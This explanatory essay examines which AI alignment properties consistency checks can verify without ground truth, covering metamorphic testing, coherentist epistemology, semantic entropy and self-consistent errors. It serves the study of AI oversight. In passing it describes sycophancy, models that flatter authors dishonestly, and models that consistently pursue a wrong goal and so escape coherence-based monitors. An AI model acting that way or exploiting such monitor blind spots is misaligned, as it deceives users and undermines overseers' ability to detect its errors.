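# Which alignment properties can be checked by internal coherence alone

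## Consistency checks and the four properties they are asked to verify

Evaluators usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing its answers with an answer key, but for some questions nobody can write the key. A chess engine may play too well for any human to grade its individual moves. Nobody can check a forecast about 2035 until 2035. A court that keeps a suspect in jail cannot find out whether the suspect would have offended again if released. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) treats these cases as one problem: once a system is better at a task than its supervisors, their judgement is a poor substitute for the ground truth (the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it).

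A consistency check compares a system's outputs with each other instead of with correct answers. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of the numbers is wrong, because a team has to get through the group stage to win. But the two numbers alone don't show which one is wrong, or whether both are. Coherence is the absence of such conflicts under a stated set of rules. Outside evidence is information that does not come from the system's own outputs, such as correct labels, measurements, resolved forecasts, and human judgements of value.

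Coherence checks are attractive for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want. If these checks could replace comparison with known correct answers, people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Whether coherence is enough depends on what the supervisors want to know, which is usually whether the system is right, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, whether its priorities are stable, and whether it says what it believes.

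### Five kinds of check

One question, about the capital of Australia, is enough to show all five.

| Kind of check | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Ask for the capital thirty times | The answers differ |
| Rewordings | Ask which city is the seat of Australia's government | A different city |
| Changed contexts | Ask again after the user remarks that it is surely Melbourne | The answer moves to Melbourne |
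| Logically related questions | Ask whether Sydney is the capital, then whether Canberra is | Yes to both |
| Self-description against behaviour | Ask whether the model keeps to its answer when users object, then object | The model does the opposite of what it announced |

A model that answers "Sydney" under every condition, and denies that Canberra is the capital, passes all five.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form for such tests. Let R be a relation among inputs x (for instance, "these two prompts mean the same") and S a relation among the outputs y ("these two answers mean the same"). Whenever R holds, S should hold too, and the score is

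φ = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1,

where the bracket counts as 1 if the implication is true and 0 if it is false. Consistent answers therefore score 0 and inconsistent ones −1. Sometimes the output should stay the same when the input changes (an invariance), and sometimes it should change in a matching way (an equivariance), as when a tester negates a question and the answer ought to flip. For self-descriptions the score depends on whether the description correctly predicts the behaviour. Ground truth does not appear in the formula.

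Repeated sampling is the simplest of the five tests. A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The agreement rate is the probability that a second, independently sampled answer matches the first. Much of the literature calls this "self-consistency", but Pres and colleagues use that word for the whole family of tests. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency. They also warn that sampling at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen, can exaggerate a model's inconsistency.

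A model can also make the opposite error of repeating one wrong answer in every sample, which is more worrying for a supervisor. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, cite this weakness and instead change the context by adding a sentence before the question that fits its topic but has no bearing on the answer. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace begins with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They compare the method to cross-examination, where a witness gains credibility by giving the same account under different questioning. The analogy also holds for a limitation of cross-examination, which is better at exposing a witness who is inventing a story than one who sincerely misremembers.

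Changing the context also exposes sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to believe. Pres and colleagues point out that each reply may look sensible on its own. The fault shows only when someone compares the replies given to users with different opinions.

When a check rewords a question, it is hard to be sure that both versions ask the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for often skipping this step, which made it impossible to tell whether the model was inconsistent or the paraphrase had changed the meaning. Using carefully validated paraphrases, it still found that models frequently answered the original question correctly and failed on an equivalent wording, and in many cases did the reverse.

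Logically related questions provide the most rules. Novikova and colleagues list negation (a statement and its opposite cannot both be true), symmetry (swapping two texts should not change a judgement about the pair) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). Other rules come from probability. For example, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) sums a model's confidence over the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the total should be 100% regardless of which one it is.

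All these tests can detect a conflict, but deciding which side of it should change requires a reason from outside the test. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which describes a method for training models to match their own accounts of themselves, starts from a model that complies with a request even though its stated rule does not predict that it will. Training can remove the conflict by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule until it predicts compliance, and the consistency score is high either way.

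### Accuracy, calibration, value stability and honesty

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that match the ground truth. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are correct. *Beyond ECE* (2026) writes the condition as

P(ŷ = y | conf = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1,

with ŷ the model's answer and y the true one. A model that is right on a fifth of its questions and attaches 20% confidence to every answer is badly inaccurate and perfectly calibrated. It is also not much use, since its confidence gives no hint as to which fifth is right. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction, and for this reason reports a separate measure of whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

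The y in that condition has to come from outside the model. Pres and colleagues treat calibration in their framework as a kind of self-description, in which the model predicts its own success rate on a question. But they add that the model cannot compute whether each sampled answer is correct, and that this requires an external source of ground truth.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for a related property that needs no such source. It measures the gap between how decisive a model's wording is and how confident the model is internally, averaged over the statements in a reply. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood and writes "certainly" does well on this measure, so despite its name, faithful calibration is closer to honesty than to calibration.

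Value stability means that a system shows the same priorities across wordings, contexts and time. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, borrowed the idea from psychology. They had models chat about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, gave them a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, and compared how the models ranked the values after each topic. In their scheme, a model instructed to play the wizard Gandalf should express Gandalf's values, but a conversation about chess should not make it rank benevolence lower. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compares answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, open-ended and multiple-choice formats, and translations.

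Another check compares a model's stated values with the ones it acts on. *Mind the Gap* (2026) has a model choose between pairs of values in the abstract, then counts which values the model favors when it picks actions in concrete dilemmas.

Deciding how much of this variation is a fault takes some judgement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) allows that a model may reasonably rank moral principles differently when the moral content differs. Variation caused by presentation order is harder to excuse. Simply reversing the order of the same trade-offs produced different rankings or violations of the ranking rules in 26 of 30 sets. None of these measures tests whether the values are good, since a model with vicious priorities can be as stable as one with decent priorities.

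Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long study of what standards AI speech should meet, separates it from its neighbours in three lines of logic, each holding for every statement S:

- Honest: states(S) → believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) → true(S)
- Truthful: states(S) → true(S)

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. The converse fails, because a system might state something true that it does not believe.

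Applying the definition to a language model requires an account of what the model believes, and it's not obvious that there is a good one. As a working definition, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives to factual questions when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. It calls a model honest when its statements under pressure match that belief, and accurate when the belief matches the truth. The benchmark therefore uses a consistency check to determine what the model believes before testing whether it is honest.

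A model can have one of these properties without another. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The language models of the time often gave the same false answers, having learned them from human text. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. A model that repeats such a misconception to everyone, both under neutral questioning and under pressure, is honest by the working definition but inaccurate.

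A model can have stable priorities and still be dishonest. Suppose a model tells every author that the manuscript is excellent, but gives a much less favorable assessment when nobody's feelings are at stake. It puts praise first whatever the wording or context of an author's question, so repeating or rewording the question will not reveal the dishonesty. Comparing the praise with the less favorable assessment will, unless the model also flatters in the neutral setting.

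### From software testing to superhuman models

Consistency checks are older than language models. In software testing, an oracle is a means of judging whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) defines the oracle problem as the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one. For most real programs, working out the right outputs by hand takes a lot of effort.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way around this problem. Suppose a program finds that the shortest route from x to y in a large network has length p, which is hard to confirm directly. If the links run both ways, the shortest route from y to x must also have length p, and if the route passes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to p. The tester therefore runs the program again on these other pairs of points and checks whether the lengths agree.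 In one of their examples, the program fails to keep the smaller of two distances when it updates its records, and it returns a route of length 34. That result would be difficult to verify in a large network, but the follow-up runs expose the error.

Choosing a relation requires knowledge of the problem. In a network with one-way links, the reverse route may well be longer, so a correct program could fail the test. Similarly, a language model that answers correctly could fail if a paraphrase changes the question's meaning. Chen and colleagues also discuss the related program checker developed by Blum, and note that an output it rejects is wrong, but one it accepts may still be wrong. Their own tests have the same limit, since a program that doubled every distance would satisfy both relations above.

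Fluri and colleagues describe their work as metamorphic testing. Their rules have the form "if the inputs satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q". If a model's answers violate Q, the model is wrong on at least one of the inputs. Earlier researchers had mostly used such tests where correct answers existed but were hard to obtain. Fluri and colleagues wanted to use them on questions whose answers humans don't know, and tried them on three tasks. The results are now dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier.

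The chess experiments tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. Rotating or mirroring certain positions cannot affect who is winning, but it changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Failures on that scale were rare, though a targeted search found several times as many as random sampling did.

In a forecasting test, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, estimated the probabilities of two events A and B and of each given the other. Bayes' rule requires that P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A). In 58.8% of cases, the model's answers broke the rule strongly, meaning that the two sides differed by more than 0.04.

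In the legal test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the records of real suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then altered the criminal record and asked again. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Fluri and colleagues attribute the low failure rate in the bail task to the small number of facts in each record, which makes it easy for a model to follow a simple rule. They note that the resulting decisions are not necessarily legally correct, so the low failure rate is not evidence of good legal judgement. Greater consistency on one check also did not carry over to the others. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its negation, its answers to the two conflicted less often, but its answers to paraphrased questions became slightly less consistent.

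A violated consistency rule is solid evidence of an error somewhere. A passed check is much harder to interpret, and how hard depends on the property. Consistency checks can test value stability directly, because it is a relation among outputs. Accuracy and calibration relate outputs to the world outside the system. Honesty relates outputs to the system's beliefs, which an outsider has to infer, usually from more of the system's own answers. For each property, one therefore has to ask what a failed check refutes, what a passed check confirms, and where a check can do neither without outside evidence.

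## What agreement among answers can and cannot prove

A consistency check has only the system's outputs to work with, so it can settle a property only if that property depends on nothing else. Value stability meets this criterion, but accuracy and calibration also depend on the facts, and honesty also depends on the system's beliefs. Whether the values are good depends on more than the outputs too, though philosophers disagree about whether coherence could settle even that.

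Usually many w are compatible with the same T. A check can confirm a property only if the property holds for every w compatible with T, and can refute it only if the property fails for every such w. Otherwise, the check can't settle the question, because it computes its verdict from T and so gives the same verdict for every w compatible with T. If the property holds for one such w and fails for another, the verdict is wrong for one of them. Asking more questions helps only if the extra answers rule out some w.

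If a model says yes to both "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", at least one answer must be wrong. If it says "Canberra" thirty times, agreement alone can't show whether the answers are all right or all wrong. There are a few exceptions. "It will either rain in Paris tomorrow or it won't" is right whatever the weather, and the transcript shows whether "I answered Canberra last time" is right.

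A conflict between answers can reveal more than agreement does. If a model answers the same yes/no question once with yes and once with no, exactly one answer is right, whatever the facts are. Matching answers could both be right or both be wrong.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a formal logic on this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. The logic works with possible scorecards, each of which lists how many items of each kind the answer key contains and how many of each the system got right. Suppose a classifier sorts ten items into kinds a and b, calling four a and six b. A ten-item test has 286 possible scorecards, but only 35 fit those totals. For example, if the key contains seven a's, the classifier cannot have been right about exactly three of its a's and one of its b's, because its other five b's would really be a's, making eight.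 The 35 remaining scorecards still range from ten right answers to none. Comparing the classifier's answers with a second classifier's would rule out more scorecards, but only if the two disagreed on some items.

### A model that reverses every answer

Suppose a model calls every true statement false and every false statement true. Its accuracy is zero, but it passes every negation check, which requires opposite answers to A and "not A". If A is true, the model calls A false and "not A" true. It also gives consistent answers when a statement is reworded, since two statements with the same meaning have the same truth value and get the same wrong answer.

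A check on conjunctions does expose it, as long as one of the two statements is true and the other false.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | true | false | false |
| Model that reverses everything | false | true | true |
| Model that reverses only simple statements | false | true | false |

When A is true and B is false, the first model contradicts itself by accepting "A and B" while rejecting A. When A and B are both true or both false, it gives the same answer to all three statements and passes. The tester doesn't know which pairs are mixed but can try many pairs. If five of ten statements are true, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain one true and one false statement and will reveal the contradiction.

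The conflict proves that at least one of the three answers is wrong, and in fact all three are. Changing only the answer about the conjunction removes the conflict and produces the last row of the table, where the model is still wrong about both A and B. That model's compound answers follow correctly from its false simple ones, so it passes the negation and conjunction checks, along with any other check built from "and", "or" and "not".

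Answers can agree with one another and still be false. If n statements are logically independent, there are 2ⁿ consistent ways to label them true or false, and only one is correct. For twenty statements, that is 1,048,576 ways. Rules that link the statements reduce the number, but false labelings can remain. For example, if each of n statements names a different city as Australia's capital, and exactly one must be true, then n consistent labelings remain, including the false one that makes Sydney the capital.

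The amount of outside evidence a supervisor needs to find the true assignment depends on what they already know about the model's errors. If they know that the model is either always right or always reversed on simple statements, a single verified answer settles all the others. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) similarly point out in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that a witness you know always lies is a very reliable source, because you can believe the opposite of what they say. Without any such knowledge, the supervisor may need n verified answers to settle n independent facts.

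### When agreement is evidence

The criterion is about certainty, and agreement can fall short of proof and still make an answer more likely to be right. Suppose a model answers questions with five options, is right 60% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly, so that it picks each wrong option 10% of the time. Two independent answers are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They agree on a wrong option with probability 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. So they match 40% of the time, and a matching answer is right with probability 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. For accuracy a and k options, the formula is

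P(right | match) = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²/(k − 1)).

A third matching answer brings the probability to 0.98. These figures depend on the two assumptions about errors and drop quickly when either one fails.

| How the second answer comes about | Both right | Same wrong answer | Probability that a matching answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, errors spread evenly | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
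| Independently, all errors on one tempting option | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Copied half the time, otherwise as in the first row | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Always copied | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In every row, a match looks the same in the transcript. Collecting statistics over many questions helps somewhat, because the agreement rate differs between some of the rows, but it doesn't determine accuracy. For example, a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time has an agreement rate of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A second model with those percentages reversed has the same agreement rate, but a matching answer is right with probability 0.69 for the first model and 0.31 for the second.

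Repeated samples from a language model are independent given the model and the question, since each is a fresh random draw. But the calculation assumes they are independent given the correct answer, and the model's misconceptions violate that assumption. If a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and has a firm false belief about each of the others, its samples always match, and a match is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes majority voting over samples as useful when errors are not perfectly correlated, and liable to fail when many samples share a misconception.

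The effect of agreement also depends on the starting accuracy. At 20%, the same as guessing among five options, a match doesn't change the probability that the answer is right. At 10%, a match lowers that probability to about 5%.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

Coherentism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified by its coherence with the believer's other beliefs, so no belief has to be secure by itself. Coherentists usually mean more by coherence than an absence of conflict. *Coherence and Incoherence* (Risberg and Fogal, 2025) points out that random, unrelated attitudes don't clash, and argues that positive coherence requires support. A consistency check sets a lower standard, because it tests only for conflict. If mutual support doesn't establish truth, passing a consistency check doesn't either.

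The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives two traditional objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal, so it's unclear how it could guide anyone to the truth about the outside world. The alternative systems objection is that every coherent system has equally coherent rivals that are incompatible with it, much like the 2ⁿ assignments above. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, notes that a well-composed novel is usually untrue but may be far more coherent than reality.

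The best-known defence of coherence comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 imagined several rather unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. There are so many possible false stories that witnesses who were all wrong would be very unlikely to pick the same one. The formula above supports this. If each witness is right only one time in ten, but has a thousand equally likely false stories to choose from, a story that two witnesses agree on is true with probability 0.93.

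Lewis required that the witnesses had not conferred and that each had at least a little credibility to start with. Laurence BonJour, defending coherentism in 1985, thought the second requirement was unnecessary. He argued that if enough independent witnesses agree, the only explanation left is that they are telling the truth.

BonJour was wrong about this, at least on the usual way of putting the claim into probabilities. Michael Huemer published a proof in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different but related facts. Let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true, and suppose that once we fix whether A is true, neither report makes the other more or less likely. Then

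odds of A after both reports = prior odds × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)].

A report with no credibility of its own is just as likely when the claim it makes is false as when it is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Each independent report of this kind multiplies the odds of the claim by 1, so the odds stay the same however many reports agree.

Lewis held that we cannot put a number on the initial credibility of our memories and don't need to, as long as it is above zero. Olsson replies that the final probability depends on that number. In the five-option example, two matching answers are right with probability 0.9 if the model's accuracy is 0.6, but only 0.42 if its accuracy is 0.3. A supervisor who cannot grade a model's answers therefore can't tell how far to trust their agreement just from knowing that the model does better than chance.

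### The impossibility results

Two theorems show that a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true than a less coherent set, even when other things are equal and the sources are independent and individually credible.

The first is due to Bovens and Hartmann. Suppose n sources each report one statement. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the statements are false, and let x be the probability that a source reports a false statement divided by the probability that it reports a true one. Reliable sources have a small x. The probability that the whole story is true, given all the reports, is

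P* = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

Now compare two invented three-part stories which are equally likely at the outset.

| | All true | One false | Two false | Three false | P* if x = 0.1 | P* if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 82% | 33% |
| Story 2 | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 86% | 31% |

With good sources, Story 2 is more likely to be true, because the main risk is a single false detail and Story 1 is more prone to that. With poor sources, the risk of several false details matters more, so Story 1 is more likely to be true. A measure of coherence that depends only on the stories' content must rank them the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that there is no such thing as a story's degree of coherence. They replace it with a partial ranking, in which one set of reports is at least as coherent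 as another only if it does at least as well at every level of reliability. Stories 1 and 2 can't be ranked this way because each does better than the other at some level of reliability.

Olsson proved the second theorem in his 2005 book *Against Coherence*. He needs only two witnesses who both name the same culprit. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out the underlying model: with probability R both witnesses are perfectly reliable, and otherwise both name suspects at random. If the prior probability that the named suspect did it is p, then after two matching reports it is

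(R + p²(1 − R)) / (R + p(1 − R)).

Suppose the reliability R is 0.2. Agreement on one of ten equally likely suspects is then 74% likely to be correct, and agreement on one of two is 67% likely. If R is 0.01, the order reverses, with 18% for ten suspects and 51% for two. So whichever agreement a measure scores as more coherent, it is less likely to be correct at some level of reliability. A measure can avoid this by giving all perfect agreement the same score, but then it can't rank these two cases.

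The model also shows how agreement can build trust in the witnesses. With ten suspects and R at 0.2, a single report leaves the probability that they are reliable at 20%, and a second matching report raises it to 71%. That works because the model leaves out witnesses who heard the same rumour. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that both are repeating a rumour that names one of the ten suspects at random, and a 60% chance that they are guessing separately. Two matching reports now make the named suspect guilty with probability 49% instead of 74%. If the rumour would have reached every witness, no number of matching reports can raise that probability above 55%. For a language model, the rumour is a misconception from its training. A supervisor who draws thirty matching samples has ruled out random guessing but is no closer to knowing whether the shared answer is true or a misconception.

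### How coherentists have replied

Huemer published the first proof against BonJour but later found a way around it. In his summary of the 2011 paper *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he drops the assumption that the reports are independent once we fix whether the claim is true. He argues that coherentists need the second witness, once the first has asserted A, to be more likely to agree if A is true than if A is false. This can hold even if neither witness has any credibility alone, although Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

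His condition shows what a supervisor has to find out. In the five-option example, the second answer matches the first with probability 0.6 if the first is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. That six-to-one ratio raises the probability that the first answer is right from 60% to 90%. If the second answer is a copy, it matches whether or not the first is right, so the probability stays at 60%. To estimate the ratio for a real model, someone has to know on which questions the first answer was right.

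Huemer also attacks the premise that coherence depends only on the content of the reports in his review of Olsson's book (Huemer 2006, *Against Coherence*). He observes that one witness who repeats a story adds nothing, while several witnesses who tell it separately provide strong support, even though the content is the same. This is a fair objection to the theorems, but it doesn't help consistency checks, because it makes the value of agreement depend on where the answers came from.

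Other critics, including Meijs and Douven (2007) in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, look for premises that a coherentist could reject. One candidate is the "other things being equal" clause. If we hold enough other factors fixed, more coherence does go with higher probability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each added condition brings the claim closer to being true by definition. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the results against BonJour don't apply when the testimonies also agree on incidental details.

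Poston accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He describes seeing an odd shadow in his toddler's room one night. Later the toddler said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old said it too, apparently in play. The first two events meant nothing to him, but after the third he searched the room and found a snake. He concludes that coherence can make us see reports as evidence when we had dismissed them as noise. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot represent this change if we started out certain that the reports were noise, so he allows people to go back and revise their starting assumptions. That seems to be how people learn, but a parent who revises in this way relies on a good deal of knowledge about snakes, shadows and children's games.

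A more modest reply is that coherence tends to indicate truth but doesn't guarantee it. The philosopher Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in which, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually came with higher probability. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its competitors, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide when more direct evidence is unavailable. This reply is the most useful one for anyone who has to supervise a system without knowing the correct answers. But it still assumes that the reports come from independent and partly reliable sources, which is the assumption most in doubt when they all come from a single model.

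### Where the rules come from

Even a failed coherence check can only be interpreted with knowledge of the subject. Suppose a tester asks a model for a country's capital and its seat of government, expecting the same answer to both. This check works for Australia, but the correct answers for the Netherlands are Amsterdam and The Hague, so a model that answers correctly fails. Likewise, "Sydney is the capital" and "Canberra is the capital" contradict each other only because Australia has a single capital, whereas South Africa has three.

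Hartmann and Trpin give the example of three scientific studies. One reports that glaciers are melting, another that the global sea level is falling, and a third that the sea surface temperature is roughly constant. The reports' wording contains no contradiction, so they are in tension only for a reader who knows some climate science. Checking answers against the rules for "not" and "and" requires less of this knowledge.

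A failed check therefore proves that either one of the answers or the rule is wrong. There may also be no right answer, and Corrada-Emmanuel stresses that logical consistency cannot establish whether an answer key exists or whether a test is a good one. Asking the model under test whether two questions are equivalent saves labour, but its judgement then becomes one more output in T. A model that wrongly treats every capital as the seat of government will judge the Dutch pair of questions equivalent, answer "Amsterdam" to both, and pass.

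## Factual accuracy: repeated samples and rewordings

The simplest check on a model's facts is to ask it the same question several times. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because the check only requires the model's answers to agree. Someone still has to decide when two answers mean the same thing, though. A program that compared only the wording would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers.

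Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread.

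The result is the semantic entropy of question x,

SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x),

where P(Cᵢ | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in group Cᵢ. If the model's developer doesn't reveal the probabilities of its words, the share of sampled answers in each group serves as an estimate, and this version worked about as well.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of asking a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Suppose seven of ten answers name the protein variant KRAS G12C and three name G12D. The semantic entropy is then 0.61, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if no two did. G12C is correct, but the entropy would also be 0.61 if seven answers had named G12D and three had named G12C.

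Farquhar and colleagues used the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that sampling again may change them. They tested six open models of the time on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, with ten samples per question. They scored the method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled answers.

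Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of one person may differ only because they cover different events. For 21 biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed an earlier method that scores each sentence of a passage by how much other samples contradict it.

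The grouping step can go wrong. When one sample gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply. Farquhar and colleagues also say that their method doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time.

That exception seems to matter more now. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven benchmarks and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, close to guessing. The entropy is zero when every sample lands in one group. Across the models they tested, this happened for 39% to 99% of wrong answers, with the lowest share on a set of ambiguous questions and the highest on summaries of financial texts.

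Some of this collapse comes from how the answers were grouped. Answers went into the same group when their similarity score passed a threshold, and two readings of a handwritten cheque that differ by one digit score as very similar. A graded measure, which keeps small differences instead of grouping answers, raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.50 to 0.77 on cheques and from 0.49 to 0.75 on the summaries. The samples therefore did disagree on these tasks, but the grouping hid it. On questions about finance and law, the graded measure only reached 0.54. These figures are rough because no benchmark had more than 200 questions, but replacing the grouping clearly doesn't solve the whole problem.

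### Scatter and bias

Statisticians split a predictor's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Variance is the scatter of the answers around the model's average answer, and bias is the distance from that average to the correct answer. For a multiple-choice question, each answer can be written as a row of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and distances are squared. A right answer then has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 2 because it is off by 1 on both the option it picks and the correct option. With this measure, the variance equals 1 minus the agreement rate.

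| The model's answers to one question | Agreement rate | Variance | Bias² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same wrong option | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Anyone can compute the first two columns from the samples alone, but the last two require the correct answer. More samples improve the estimate of the variance but give no information about the bias, so a sampling check cannot detect bias however much computing power it uses.

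In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested four detectors of this kind, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on 16 older open models and three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of detector and benchmark, the scores differed significantly between questions where the model kept its answer when the prompt changed and questions where it didn't. The scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only six pairings. The researchers conclude that the detectors measure consistency and not correctness. That is a little too strong, because the scores showed both differences in five pairings. But on TruthfulQA, the collection of popular misconceptions, none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones.

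How much of a model's error is scatter therefore determines how much a sampling check can find. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this share, which they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

with both sums running over the questions in a test. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, all of its error is scatter. They drew at least 30 samples for each question and used science and general-knowledge tests, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their main results use a different measure of error from the one in the table above, but squared error gave a similar picture.

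The longer the models reasoned before answering, the larger the share of scatter. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers checked whether difficulty alone explained this by splitting the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half showed more scatter, although its accuracy was about the same.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, although that trend was noisy.

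This suggests that sampling checks could be fairly useful on long and difficult tasks, where much of the error seems to be of the kind they can detect. But Hägele and colleagues needed known correct answers to measure bias, and a supervisor of a superhuman system wouldn't have them. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions and let the models reply freely, they could report only how much the replies varied.

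They also warn that they chose tasks on which the models had probably been trained towards the right goal. If the training target is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Many alignment researchers most fear a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and such a model's answers would show little of the variation that a coherence check detects.

Scatter is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in batches. The variance was inversely proportional to the batch size, while the bias did not change. A developer who averages samples this way gets a more accurate system, but its remaining mistakes are more consistent, so its agreement with itself is weaker evidence that its answers are correct than it was before.

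### Errors that every sample repeats

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats across samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent only if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning.

They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. This fits the Qwen3 results on easy questions, since trivia needs recall more than long reasoning.

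Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on each kind of error separately. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
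| Self-assessment | The model's verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | The model's internal activity, plus labelled examples | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | The internal activity of both models, plus labelled examples | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

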